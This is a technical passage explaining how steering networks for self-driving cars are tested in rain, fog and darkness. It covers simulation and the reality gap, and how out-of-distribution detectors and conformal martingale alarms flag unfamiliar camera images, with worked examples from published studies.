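Testers can also add weather to existing images, without a three-dimensional simulation. DeepTest, from 2018, added synthetic rain and fog to driving images. DeepRoad, from the same year, used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (2025) describes DeepRoad and also TACTIC, which used a similar network to turn clear scenes into rainy, foggy, snowy and night scenes.

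These tools use metamorphic testing, which doesn't require knowing the correct steering command for the new image. Changing the weather leaves the right command roughly the same, so the tester compares the network's output before and after the change. With a tolerance of 1 degree, a network that steers 2 degrees left on the clear image passes if it steers 2.3 degrees left on the rainy one and fails if it steers 5 degrees left. However, a network can pass while being wrong on both images, as it would with 2 and 2.3 degrees if it should have steered straight ahead.

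Recent versions use newer image generators. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion XL, a model that can redraw an existing picture, to test a DAVE-2 network. The source images came from crashes in the Udacity driving simulator, in conditions that included fog, rain and snow. The paper sets the alteration strength to 0.2, on a scale where 0 leaves the picture unchanged and 1 replaces it. A low setting helps keep the road in place, which the comparison requires, but presumably also limits how severe the weather can look.

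Comparing commands on stored images is an open-loop test, with the drawbacks that Codevilla and colleagues measured. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) describe closed-loop testing software that alters the images a network receives as it drives in a simulator. They collected 38 kinds of alteration from the literature and kept 32, including fog, snow and brightness. They dropped the GAN-based ones because a GAN works properly only on images like its training images. All 32 alterations caused failures at some severity, both on single images and in simulated driving.

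The team set the severity scale by eye. They strengthened each alteration until they could no longer make out the scene, took the level just before that as the maximum, and divided the range into five equal steps. A person could still see the road at the highest level, so it is fair to fault the network for failing there. But level 3 fog has no stated visibility in metres, and it is not necessarily as common or as severe as level 3 brightness.

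### Searching for weather that causes failures

All the tests described so far use conditions that someone chose or drew at random. When there are several settings, these tests can easily miss the combination that causes a crash. Four settings with 11 values each give 14,641 combinations, and simulating them all at 20 seconds per drive would take about 81 hours. A search program instead tries a small sample and scores each drive, for example by how close the car came to the edge of its lane. It then slightly changes the settings that produced the worst drives and tries again. After enough rounds, most of its trials are near settings where the car leaves its lane.

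*Drivora* (2026) presents a common software base for this kind of search, and cites earlier work that learned which settings of a vehicle's surroundings cause the most collisions. *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* presents DESIGNATE, a tool that combines a search in a simulator with a GAN that makes the simulated images look more realistic. Its developers report that this works better for testing and retraining than transforming images alone, though they were evaluating their own tool.

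Other search tools vary the traffic but not the weather. SAFE-SIM, described in the survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), finds where the paths of two cars cross and picks accelerations and positions likely to make them collide there.

A search deliberately favours bad conditions, so its crash rate does not estimate how often the car would crash in ordinary weather. It can also select conditions that rarely occur outdoors, such as a downpour from a clear sky, because CARLA lets the user set rain and cloud independently. Some simulators give different results when the same test runs twice, so testers need to repeat a crash found by search before trying to fix its cause.

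### Whether simulated results hold for real cars

Researchers use the term "reality gap" for the difference between a simulated test and the corresponding real one. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) review 235 studies of this gap and describe two ways it misleads engineers. If simulated conditions are easier than real ones, tests can miss failures and create false confidence, and flaws in the simulator can cause failures that no real car would have.

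A simulator can underestimate stopping distances in rain if it leaves the tyres' grip unchanged, as the braking study did. Assuming typical friction coefficients of 0.8 for dry asphalt and 0.5 for wet, a full emergency stop from 95 km/h takes about 44 metres on the dry road and 71 on the wet one. The car in the study starts about 100 metres from the obstacle, so it can wait roughly two seconds before braking hard on the dry road but only about one second on the wet road. An alarm that comes in time in the simulation could therefore come too late in real rain.

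Simulators also render rain imperfectly. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* uses an image generator to modify CARLA's images because they were not realistic enough for its purposes. Among other things, this improved the look of wet roads. A detector tested on rendered rain may have learned to recognise a trait of the rendering that real rain lacks.

Simulator tests may also cover too few places. Ramakrishna and colleagues drove all their scenes in one CARLA town, so their results don't show whether the detector would recognise heavy rain on streets with different buildings or trees. Chen and Wang (2025), in *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles Through Out-of-Distribution Monitoring*, a master's thesis supervised at Volvo Cars, compared images from one CARLA town with images from others, but their monitor was for an object detector rather than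 a steering network, and they did not test it on real roads. A detector that caught all 92 of Cai and Koutsoukos's rainy episodes could still miss up to about 3 per cent of such episodes, at 95 per cent confidence. This figure applies only to rain that is rendered by CARLA and increases in the same way.

Of the 235 studies in the review, 132 compared simulation with reality directly or in matched conditions. Only 61 reported more than one of four kinds of measurement: how well the sensor data match, how the driving system behaves, how the vehicle moves, and whether the outcome is safe. Showing that simulated images resemble real ones does not establish whether a network would crash the car in the same places in both.

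Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared driving failures across matching simulated and real tests. They trained a DAVE-2 network to steer a small car around obstacles, using real camera images from 50 laps of an indoor track. They then tested it in four setups. In the first, everything was simulated. In the second, the real car drove around the track but the network received simulated images. In the third, the network received real images with virtual obstacles drawn into them, and in the fourth, everything was real. A run failed if the car left its lane or hit an obstacle.

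| Failed runs of the steering network | All simulated | Real car, simulated images | Real images, virtual obstacles | All real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training room, obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Training room, obstacles in and just after a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| New room with a different track | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In the harder test in the training room, the simulator produced failures that never occurred in reality. Replacing the simulated car with a real one didn't help, but replacing the simulated images with real ones did, so the images were the main cause. The network had been trained only on real images, so the simulated ones were themselves out-of-distribution (OOD), which may explain the failures. The simulated car also moved differently from the real one, with a left-turn radius about 45 per cent too small,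 but this mattered less.

The result from the new room is more worrying for tests of unfamiliar conditions. The real car failed every run, covering 37 per cent of the track on average, while the simulated car completed every run. According to the team, the simulator's fixed visuals hid the change in surroundings that confused the network. The team also tested a second driving system, which used a depth sensor to find obstacles. It failed in four of eight real runs of the harder test and in none of the simulated ones. When given the true positions of the obstacles, it succeeded in every real and simulated run, so its failures also came from perception.

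These tests involved only a few runs with a small car indoors, and none varied the rain or the lighting. The CARLA studies train and test on images from the same simulator, which avoids one of the problems. But their detectors have therefore learned what simulated images look like, and would probably flag a real image as unfamiliar even on a dry, overcast day. Using such a detector on a real car would require retraining it on real images, choosing new alarm thresholds and measuring its errors again.

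## How can a detector score how unfamiliar one camera image is?

Most of the work in retraining a detector for a real car goes into the part that scores each image. This nonconformity score should be low for images like those in the training data and high for all others. The most direct way to get the score is to compare a new image with every training image. Cai and Koutsoukos (2022), in *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, tried this on the simulated braking system from their earlier paper. They measured the pixel-by-pixel distance from each new image to all 8,160 training images and used the sum of the ten smallest distances as the score. This took about two seconds per image, but the camera produced a new image every 50 milliseconds.

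Faster detectors use a neural network that has learned the patterns in the training images in advance, so the car doesn't have to store the images or search through them.

### Reconstruction error

In a variational autoencoder (VAE), an encoder network compresses an image into a small set of latent variables, and a decoder network turns them back into an image. For each latent variable, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the VAE draws a random value from the normal distribution they define. In the braking system, the encoder compresses an image of 150,528 numbers (224 by 224 pixels in three colours) into 1,024 latent variables. These can't hold a full copy of the image, so the VAE has to rely on what the training images have in common.

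Training minimizes the sum of two terms:

loss = reconstruction error + divergence of the latent variables from the standard normal distribution

The reconstruction error is typically the squared difference between the image x and its reconstruction x̂, summed over all pixels. The divergence pulls every μ towards 0 and every σ towards 1. Without it, the encoder could assign each training image its own tiny, isolated region of values, and the decoder would produce nonsense for the values in between.

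After training, the reconstruction error can serve as the score:

score = ‖x − x̂‖²

The reconstruction error should rise on an out-of-distribution image because the decoder has learned to reconstruct only what appeared in training. The VAE that Cai and Koutsoukos trained on light rain failed to reproduce some details of heavy rain, such as the water on the ground.

The same score can also rise on a familiar scene that contains fine detail. During one drive in light rain, the car passed a speed-limit sign that the VAE reconstructed poorly, and the score stayed high until the sign was out of view. Across all test drives, the scores for light and heavy rain overlapped by about 32 per cent, even when Cai and Koutsoukos combined several reconstructions of each image. Part of this overlap occurred because the rain increased gradually during the test.

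Darkness can lower the score because the error depends on the size of the pixel values. Suppose the VAE gets every pixel wrong by 20 per cent. On a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel of 0.5 is then off by 0.1, which gives a squared error of 0.01, while a darker pixel of 0.15 is off by 0.03, which gives 0.0009. The dark image's score is about one-eleventh as high, although its reconstruction is just as bad in relative terms.

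Feng, Ng and Easwaran (2021), in *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications*, found that reconstruction error is poor at detecting dark images. They trained a VAE on daytime driving from Synthia, a simulated dataset, and tested it on 6,660 ordinary images and 6,660 darkened ones. When they set the threshold to catch 95 per cent of the dark images, precision was 0.54, so the detector also flagged about 80 per cent of the ordinary images.

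### A VAE that also steers

One remedy is to judge each pixel's error against the spread that the VAE itself produces. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues, in *Variational Autoencoder for End-to-End Control of Autonomous Driving with Novelty Detection*, decode 20 random samples of the latent variables for every image. They then compute the mean and standard deviation of each reconstructed pixel and average the following ratio over the whole image:

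score = average of |x − mean of x̂| / standard deviation of x̂

A bright pixel with an error of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05 contributes 0.1/0.05 = 2 to the score, while a dark pixel with an error of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01 contributes 0.03/0.01 = 3. Dark pixels therefore keep their influence on the score as long as their standard deviation shrinks along with their error.

The team trained the VAE on daytime recordings from a Toyota Prius in the Boston area and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the training scores. The detector flagged 97 per cent of the frames recorded at night and every frame from a period when the camera had set its white balance incorrectly.

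These detection rates on real images are high, but Amini and colleagues don't report the plain reconstruction error for the same frames, so it is unclear how much the division helps. Headlights and street lamps also make a night scene differ from a uniformly darkened day scene, and bright objects the VAE can't reproduce would raise the score with or without the division. The implied false-positive rate of 5 per cent applies to images the VAE trained on. New daytime images may well exceed the threshold more often, which is why other detectors set it on a separate calibration set.

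The VAE in this study is also the steering network. One of its 25 latent variables is the steering command, and the training loss includes the squared difference between this command and the human driver's. On validation data, the steering loss was about 4.4, against 3.8 for an ordinary steering network, and the team describes the effect as a mean error of only 1.4 degrees at the steering wheel. The other 24 variables had no labels. When the team changed some of them one at a time and decoded the result, the lane markings, surrounding vehicles or weather in the picture changed.

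Sharing an encoder between steering and detection saves computation, but an encoder error can then make both fail. If the encoder gives an unfamiliar image values typical of a familiar one, the steering command may be wrong and the detector can't identify the problem from the latent variables. The score then depends entirely on how much the decoder's reconstruction differs from the camera image.

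### Why image likelihood is a poor detector

A detector can also score an image by its likelihood, which is how probable the image is under the distribution of training images. Unfamiliar images should have a low likelihood. A VAE can approximate the likelihood, but in practice this approximation is closely tied to the reconstruction error. Feng and colleagues show that if the decoder treats pixel errors as normally distributed with a fixed variance, its negative log-likelihood is half the squared reconstruction error plus a constant. The likelihood therefore has the same problem with dark images as the reconstruction error.

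McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*, tested likelihood with a small remote-controlled car. They trained a VAE on images from one building and computed the likelihood of images from another, with different floors, walls and corridor widths. The likelihoods for the two buildings overlapped considerably, so no threshold could separate them well. The test changed the building and not the weather, but this change was at least as visible as a moderate increase in rain.

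The team then calculated how many crashes the car would have avoided if a person had taken over whenever the likelihood was low. With the person in control half of the time, this rule would have averted 23.6 per cent of the crashes. Random handovers for half of the time should avert roughly half of them, so the VAE must have assigned higher than average likelihoods to the images before a crash, possibly because the camera image is mostly wall when a car is about to hit one, and a plain wall is easy to reconstruct.

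Simple images tend to have a high likelihood whether or not they resemble the training data. For example, if a biased coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. It is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails. But it will almost certainly never occur, because there is only one such sequence and an enormous number of mixed ones. Similarly, a blank grey image can have a higher likelihood than any real street scene, even though no camera in the training set ever recorded one.

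Feng and colleagues showed this effect in a VAE trained on handwritten Japanese characters. When they used likelihood to distinguish these characters from handwritten digits, the AUROC was 0.504, about the same as guessing. They then corrected the score for each image's simplicity, measured by entropy (which is low when the pixels in a neighbourhood are nearly alike), and the AUROC rose to 0.939.

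They apply the same correction to driving images:

corrected score = squared error × max(1, average entropy of the training images / entropy of the new image)

The average entropy of the Synthia training images is 4.66, so a dark image with an entropy of 3.1 has its error multiplied by 1.5. (The printed formula has a minimum in place of the maximum, which contradicts the paper's own description that only images with below-average entropy need correcting.)

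With this correction, precision on the darkened images rose from 0.54 to 0.71, so the share of ordinary images that raised an alarm fell from about 80 to about 40 per cent, which is still too high for the detector to be usable on its own. Precision for artificial fog rose from 0.63 to 0.79 on nuScenes, a dataset recorded on real streets, but did not rise on Synthia. Feng and colleagues suspect that average entropy is a poor measure for very bright images. The correction did not improve detection of rain, which barely changes an image's entropy.

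### Divergence of the latent variables

A detector can also skip the decoder and score the latent variables directly. For each one, it computes the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the encoder's normal distribution and the standard normal:

divergence = ½ (μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

The score is the sum of the divergences for some or all of the latent variables. A variable's divergence is zero if μ is 0 and σ is 1, and ½ (4 + 0.25 + 1.39 − 1), or 2.32, if μ is 2 and σ is 0.5. Training keeps these divergences low on familiar images, but an unfamiliar image should produce unusual means or spreads.

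However, the formula measures distance from the standard normal, not from the training images. A latent variable that carries precise information about a familiar image has a small σ. With μ at 1 and σ at 0.1, the divergence is 2.31, practically the same as in the previous example, although these values may be typical for that variable. Fog or darkness may also leave so little information in an image that the encoder returns a μ near 0 and a σ near 1. The divergence then falls towards zero on an image that the detector should flag.

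In tests on nuScenes, Feng and colleagues found that a score of this kind could hardly detect rain. They computed it from nine latent variables of a β-VAE, a variant that weights the divergence more heavily in training. On 480 dry images and 480 copies with artificial rain, the score's precision was 0.504 at a true-positive rate of 95 per cent, compared with 0.5 for raising an alarm on every image. The reconstruction error reached a precision of 0.65 on the same images.

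### Adding the motion between images

A short video of rain shows how the streaks and blurred patches move, which a single photograph cannot show. Feng and colleagues therefore compute optical flow, an estimate of how far each part of the picture moves from one frame to the next. Seven consecutive frames yield six flow fields, which cover about a quarter of a second at 25 frames a second. One encoder receives the horizontal movement and another the vertical. The score is the sum of the divergences of the encoders' 24 latent variables.

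The flow score was far better than the reconstruction error at detecting rain on Synthia. At a true-positive rate of 95 per cent, its precision was 0.97 for artificial rain added to the images and 0.96 for rain rendered by the simulator, against 0.51 and 0.63 for the reconstruction error. On nuScenes, the flow score had the higher precision (0.71 against 0.65), but the reconstruction error had the higher AUROC (0.87 against 0.83). Feng and colleagues suspect that white rain stands out more in the darker nuScenes images, which helps a score based on colour.

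Rain falls mostly downwards, and using only the vertical half of the score raised the AUROC on nuScenes from 0.84 to 0.88. A longer series of frames also helped. In a version with a modified loss, precision rose from 0.55 with one flow field to 0.74 with six.

The team also trained each detector on one dataset and tested it on the other, with rain or hazardous movement as the condition to detect. The two scores based on single images had an AUROC around or below 0.5 in six of eight tests. The flow score's AUROC fell by at most 0.026 when trained on nuScenes and 0.064 when trained on Synthia. Every image from the other dataset, including the dry ones, is OOD under the definition based on training data, so high single-image scores on all of them were arguably correct. But a detector that raises an alarm on every new street is little use for detecting rain, and optical flow removes much of what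 makes one street look different from another.

Optical flow also removes some effects of weather. Feng and colleagues added fog to two driving sequences and found that the flow hardly changed. They present this as an advantage because they also want to detect dangerous movement, such as a car cutting in, when visibility is poor. But a detector that relied on flow to notice the fog itself would miss it. They did not test the flow score on darkness or fog, where they used only the entropy-corrected reconstruction error. Optical flow also assumes that each point keeps its brightness from one frame to the next. Brightness changes suddenly when a car leaves a tunnel, so the flow score might jump for reasons unrelated to movement.

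### Distance from a learned centre

VAEs learn to reproduce images, and their usefulness for detection is a by-product. Deep support vector data description (SVDD) trains a network for detection directly. The network φ maps each image to a short list of numbers, which is a point in space, and training pulls the points for all training images towards a fixed centre c. The score is the squared distance from the centre:

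score = ‖φ(x) − c‖²

If the centre is at (1, 2), a familiar image at (1.1, 1.8) scores 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and a rainy one at (2, 3.5) scores 1 + 2.25 = 3.25.

The easiest way to minimize this distance would be to map every image to the centre, which would make the score useless. To prevent this, Cai and Koutsoukos take the usual precautions. They remove the constant terms from the network's layers, which would let it output c for any image, and avoid activation functions with an upper limit. They also start from the weights of a trained autoencoder and set c to the network's average output for the training images before SVDD training begins.

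In the rain tests, SVDD scores for familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped less than VAE reconstruction errors did. The speed-limit sign also affected SVDD scores less, since SVDD doesn't have to reconstruct it.

The training set contains no unfamiliar images, so nothing in training pushes them away from the centre. If the training images range from dim to bright, the network can reduce its loss by making its output independent of brightness. An image much brighter than any of these may then also land near the centre. SVDD is therefore likely to be least sensitive to the conditions that varied most in training, and an experiment that changes only the rain can't reveal this weakness.

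### Distance between features

Cai and Koutsoukos's search through the training images was slow because it compared raw pixels. A detector can instead compare features, the numbers that a late layer of a neural network computes from an image. Their braking network has a layer with 100 features, so comparing those would involve about 1,500 times fewer values per image than comparing pixels. The distances would probably also be more meaningful, because two pictures of the same road differ in thousands of pixels if the camera moves slightly, but their features may be almost the same.

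The detector can add up the distances to the nearest training images, as before, or summarize the training features by their means and standard deviations. If the features are uncorrelated, the second approach gives:

score = Σ ((hᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ)²

Here hᵢ is the value of feature i for the new image, and mᵢ and sᵢ are its mean and standard deviation over the training images. A deviation of 0.5 from the mean adds 0.25 to the score if sᵢ is 1, and 25 if sᵢ is 0.1. The Mahalanobis distance generalizes this score to account for correlations between features. It can be high for an unusual combination of ordinary values, such as the heavy rain in bright light at the start of one of Ramakrishna and colleagues' test scenes.

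The detector can use features from the steering network itself, which adds almost no computation because the network already produces them. These features reflect what matters for steering, but training rewards the network for discarding everything else, possibly including signs that the image is unfamiliar. If glare produces the same features as an ordinary straight road, the network will steer straight ahead and the unfamiliarity score will stay low.

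A large vision model trained on millions of varied pictures is likely to keep more information about the weather, but its features may also respond to many things that don't affect steering, such as the style of the buildings. Some vision models are trained to produce the same features for a picture and a brightened copy of it, which helps them recognize objects but makes them less suited to detecting a change in light.

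The driving studies by Amini, Cai, Feng, McAllister and their colleagues don't include a feature distance, so they can't show whether it would detect rain or darkness better than the scores they tested.

### Weighting the parts of the image that affect steering

A detector that looks at the whole image can score it as unfamiliar because of something irrelevant to driving. McAllister and colleagues give the example of a robot trained in buildings with white ceilings. It may drive just as well under a black ceiling, but such a detector will raise an alarm.

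Cai and Koutsoukos address this with saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to the output of the network that the detector monitors. They use two methods. VisualBackProp takes the internal responses of the deepest image-processing layers and traces them back to the pixels at increasing resolution. I-GOS searches for a mask that changes the network's output as much as possible when applied to the image. In both cases, the pixel weights add up to the same total for every image. The weighted reconstruction error is then the average of:

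weight of the pixel × (x − x̂)²

Suppose half of an image is sky, with a squared reconstruction error of 0.04, and half is road, with an error of 0.01. The plain average is 0.025. If the sky gets 10 per cent of the weight and the road 90 per cent, the weighted average is 0.013. If rain then raises the road's error to 0.04, the weighted average also rises to 0.04. SVDD does not reconstruct the image, so Cai and Koutsoukos multiply the image by the saliency map and train the network on the result.

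The weighting reduced the effect of the speed-limit sign, but the evidence for a general benefit is weak. The complete detectors, which combine scores over time, raised very few false alarms even without it. With saliency maps added, the total number of false alarms over six settings of the VAE detector fell from four to three, while the total for SVDD rose from four to five. Cai and Koutsoukos kept the thresholds chosen for the unweighted scores, so better tuning might have shown a larger benefit.

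The maps also delayed the alarm, by about four frames for the VAE and one for SVDD. At 20 frames a second and 95 km/h, a car travels about 5 metres in four frames. Cai and Koutsoukos consider the later alarm more appropriate, because the network's distance estimates are still accurate just after the rain leaves the training range. Their view is reasonable if the detector is meant to predict errors, but the delay is a drawback if the aim is to detect unfamiliar rain as early as possible.

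The saliency map comes from the same network whose reliability is in doubt. If spray hides a lane marking and the network responds to a bright reflection instead, the map gives the reflection a high weight and the hidden marking a low one. The score then largely excludes the part of the image where the marking was hidden.

### What each score needs

None of these scores needs weather labels for training, since all of them are trained only on familiar images, but someone still has to make sure that those images contain only familiar conditions. Amini and colleagues labelled every frame of their recordings with the time of day, weather and road type so that they could choose which frames to train on. Examples of bad weather also help in choosing thresholds, and Cai and Koutsoukos used their rainy episodes for this.

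The scores differ in whether they need access to the steering network, which a supplier may not provide, and in how much computation they require. Cai and Koutsoukos timed their detectors on a desktop computer with a graphics card, and Feng and colleagues used a different workstation, so their times aren't directly comparable.

| Score | Access to the steering network | Computation for each image | Measured time |
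|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | No | Encoder and decoder | 31 ms with ten reconstructions (Cai and Koutsoukos); 13 ms with one (Feng and colleagues) |
| Latent divergence | No | Encoder only | 7 ms (Feng and colleagues) |
| Latent divergence of optical flow | No | Optical flow and two encoders | 8 ms (Feng and colleagues) |
| Deep SVDD | No | One network | 2 ms (Cai and Koutsoukos) |
| Feature distance | Yes, unless a separate vision model supplies the features | A comparison of features, plus the vision model if there is one | Not measured in either study |
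| Saliency weighting | Yes | A saliency map in addition to another score | 1 to 5 ms extra (Cai and Koutsoukos) |

All the measured times are shorter than the 50 milliseconds between images in the braking simulation, but the differences matter more on a small computer. Feng and colleagues ran three detectors on a Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer, with an add-on chip for neural networks. The single-image latent divergence took 21 milliseconds, and a reduced flow score that uses only two frames took 58. The reconstruction error took 492 milliseconds because most of the decoder could not run on the chip. A car moving at 15 metres per second travels more than 7 metres in those 492 milliseconds.

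## How does a detector turn a stream of images into an alarm?

A detector that sounds an alarm whenever a single image scores above a threshold will raise far too many false alarms. If 1 per cent of familiar images exceed the threshold and the camera delivers 20 images a second, there will be a false alarm about every five seconds. To reduce the rate to one an hour, engineers would have to set the threshold so high that only 1 familiar image in 72,000 exceeded it. The detector would then miss many images of moderately heavy rain, because their scores overlap with those of light rain.

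Cai and Koutsoukos avoid this problem by requiring several unusual scores before raising an alarm. In their braking simulation, the detector converts each score to a p-value, combines a group of p-values into one measure of evidence, and raises an alarm when that measure is high enough. Ramakrishna and colleagues use the same steps for a steering network.

### From a score to a p-value

A raw score means little by itself, since a reconstruction error of 900 may be ordinary for one VAE and extreme for another. The detector therefore compares it with the scores of the calibration set. Cai and Koutsoukos recorded 2,040 calibration images under the same random conditions as the training images and stored their scores in order. The p-value of a new image is:

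p = k / n

Here n is the number of calibration images and k is the number that score at least as high as the new image. If 20 of the 2,040 calibration images score that high, p is 0.0098. For familiar images, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about one in ten is below 0.1 and one in a hundred is below 0.01. Unfamiliar images should produce many low p-values.

### Combining p-values

The next step works like a series of bets that the images are unfamiliar. For a chosen number ε between 0 and 1, each bet multiplies the stake by:

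ε × p^(ε−1)

With ε at 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the stake by 5, and a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. The average multiplier over all p-values from 0 to 1 is 1, so familiar images leave the stake unchanged on average. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale. A large gain is evidence that the p-values are lower than familiar images would produce.

The best ε depends on how low the p-values turn out to be. With ε at 0.1, the bet pays 6.3 for a p-value of 0.01 but loses money on a p-value of 0.1. Cai and Koutsoukos avoid having to choose by averaging over all values of ε, which gives the mixture martingale for N p-values:

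M = ∫₀¹ [ε p₁^(ε−1) × ε p₂^(ε−1) × … × ε p_N^(ε−1)] dε

If a is the sum of −ln p over the N p-values, and a is well above N, the natural logarithm of M is approximately:

ln M ≈ a + ln(N!) − (N + 1) × ln a

For ten p-values of 0.01, a is 46.05, and ln M is 46.05 + 15.10 − 42.13, or about 19. The table gives this case and three others, using the full integral where the approximation is too rough.

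| Ten p-values | ln M |
|---|---|
| All 0.5 | −1.6 |
| Nine at 0.5 and one at 0.001 | −0.4 |
| All 0.1 | 3.6 |
| All 0.01 | 19.0 |

A single very unusual image hardly matters if the other nine are ordinary, while ten moderately unusual ones add up.

Cai and Koutsoukos obtain their group of p-values in two ways. With deep SVDD, they calculate one for each of the last N images. With the VAE, they draw N random reconstructions of the current image and calculate a p-value from the error of each.

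### When a p-value is zero

An image that scores higher than every calibration image has a p-value of zero. This makes the multiplier ε × p^(ε−1) infinite, and therefore M too, whatever the other p-values are. A single such image therefore triggers the alarm, which defeats the purpose of combining several.

Familiar images can cause this too. A new image from familiar conditions has a 1 in 2,041 chance of scoring higher than all 2,040 calibration images. At 20 images a second, that would happen about every 100 seconds on average.

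The usual repair is to add one to both counts:

p = (k + 1) / (n + 1)

This treats the new image as a member of the group it is compared with. The lowest possible p-value is now 1/2,041, or 0.00049, and the highest possible ln M for ten p-values is about 44. Cai and Koutsoukos's published formula doesn't include the repair, though their software presumably guarded against zeros somehow.

### Adding up the evidence over time

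With the VAE, M describes only the current image, so a badly reconstructed traffic sign could still set off an alarm. Cai and Koutsoukos therefore add a CUSUM test, short for cumulative sum:

S = max(0, previous S + x − δ)

Here x is the new evidence and δ is an allowance subtracted at every image. The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold τ, and then usually resets S to zero. Cai and Koutsoukos use ln M as x because M can grow so large that a single image would outweigh everything else in the sum. For example, when ln M is 19, M is about 180 million.

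One of their settings uses ten reconstructions, a δ of 6 and a τ of 156. On ordinary images, ln M is around −1.6, and S stays at zero. If ln M jumps to 19, S grows by 13 per image and passes 156 after 12 images, or 0.6 seconds, which triggers the alarm. If a traffic sign instead raises ln M to 12 for ten images, S reaches 60 and falls back to zero after the sign leaves view, so there is no alarm.

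The SVDD detector has no CUSUM test and raises an alarm as soon as ln M exceeds τ. With a window of ten images and a τ of 14, it needs nine p-values of 0.01 to raise an alarm if the tenth is 0.5. Five p-values at the lowest possible value are also enough.

Ramakrishna and colleagues use both a window of 20 images and a CUSUM test with a δ of 14 and a τ of 100. An unusual image therefore counts repeatedly, affecting ln M for as long as it stays in the window. With these settings, 2,000 calibration images and the add-one repair, S takes at least 12 or 13 images to pass 100 after a sudden change, even if every new image scores higher than the whole calibration set. The paper reports an average delay of 12.6 images, or about one second, across its four unfamiliar scenes. The scores may well have risen almost at once, with the window and the threshold causing nearly all of the delay.

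### What the conformal guarantee covers

Statisticians call the comparison with a calibration set conformal anomaly detection. If a new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images, the probability that its p-value is 0.01 or lower is at most 1 per cent. This limit holds exactly with the add-one repair and approximately without it. It applies to any way of scoring images, because a familiar image is equally likely to take any place in the ranking.

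The guarantee limits false alarms but not misses. A detector that gave every image a random score would satisfy it, yet detect rain no better than chance. The probability that an image with a p-value of 0.01 is familiar depends on how often unfamiliar images occur, so it needn't be 1 per cent. The 1 per cent false-alarm rate is also an average over all familiar images, so the rate could be far higher on a road lined with traffic signs that the VAE reconstructs badly.

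The guarantee requires the new image and the calibration images to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Images drawn independently from one distribution satisfy this. The martingale requires a whole run of new images to be exchangeable with the calibration set, so that the p-values are practically independent of one another.

Consecutive video frames do not meet this requirement. Suppose that 1 per cent of familiar images show a nearby traffic sign and that these images have the highest scores. Each has a p-value of about 0.01 or less. If the images were independent, ten in a row would have a probability of 1 in 10²⁰. But a car that passes a sign may well film it for ten frames, and ln M then reaches 19 even though the drive is familiar.

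### Do a short window or repeated samples solve the problem?

Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that video frames depend on one another, and say that a martingale over a long sequence would keep growing even on familiar images. For the SVDD detector, they therefore use a short window. They argue that if the camera records much faster than the scene changes, consecutive images differ mainly through random disturbances and noise, and can be treated as exchangeable.

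This argument may show that the ten images in a window are exchangeable with one another, but the test requires them to be exchangeable with the calibration images, which come from many different moments. If the scene barely changes within a window, all ten images share whatever is unusual about it and their p-values rise and fall together, so the argument supports the objection.

Cai and Koutsoukos (2022) chose the window length by measuring autocorrelation, how closely scores at different times move together. Its average absolute value fell below 0.1 at time scales above nine images, so they used windows of ten or more. But a low average over a longer span doesn't make neighbouring images independent, and the images in a ten-image window are all close neighbours.

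Cai and Koutsoukos claimed in 2020 that the VAE detector's repeated reconstructions were exchangeable and their p-values independent. In 2022 they still called the reconstructions exchangeable but dropped the claim of independence, because the reconstructions all depend on the same input image and don't come from the same distribution as the calibration data. If an image has a p-value of about 0.01, most of its ten reconstructions will too. Then ln M can reach 19 on about 1 per cent of familiar images, whereas with independent p-values it would do so on fewer than 1 in 100 million.

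The extra samples therefore add little evidence. When Cai and Koutsoukos went from 5 reconstructions to 20, they had to raise δ from 5 to 16–18 and τ from under 50 to about 250. The average delay stayed between 17 and 20 images. Twenty reconstructions also took about 65 milliseconds, longer than the 50 milliseconds between images.

Their results also allow a rough check of whether the p-values were independent. If they were independent and evenly spread, M would average 1 and could exceed e¹⁶, about 8.9 million, in at most 1 window in 8.9 million. The 108 test episodes with familiar rain contain roughly 15,000 images, assuming that each episode lasts about seven seconds, so the chance of even one false alarm would be below 0.2 per cent. With a window of 20 images and a τ of 16, Cai and Koutsoukos observed one. A p-value of zero can't explain it, because M would then have been infinite, yet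 raising τ to 17 removed the false alarm.

The detectors can still work without the guarantee. Low p-values indicate unusual images, and several in a row are better evidence than one. But engineers can't calculate the false-alarm rate from the formula, so they have to measure it.

### Results from the 200 braking episodes

Cai and Koutsoukos ran their detectors on the 200 braking episodes. The table shows each detector at a more sensitive and a less sensitive setting. For each setting, it gives the number of false alarms in the 108 episodes where the rain stayed within the training range, and the average delay before an alarm in the other 92, measured from the moment the rain left that range.

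| Detector | More sensitive setting | Less sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|
| VAE, 5 reconstructions | 2 false alarms, 17.9 images | 0 false alarms, 19.8 images |
| VAE, 10 reconstructions | 0 false alarms, 18.7 images | 0 false alarms, 19.3 images |
| VAE, 20 reconstructions | 2 false alarms, 17.6 images | 0 false alarms, 18.5 images |
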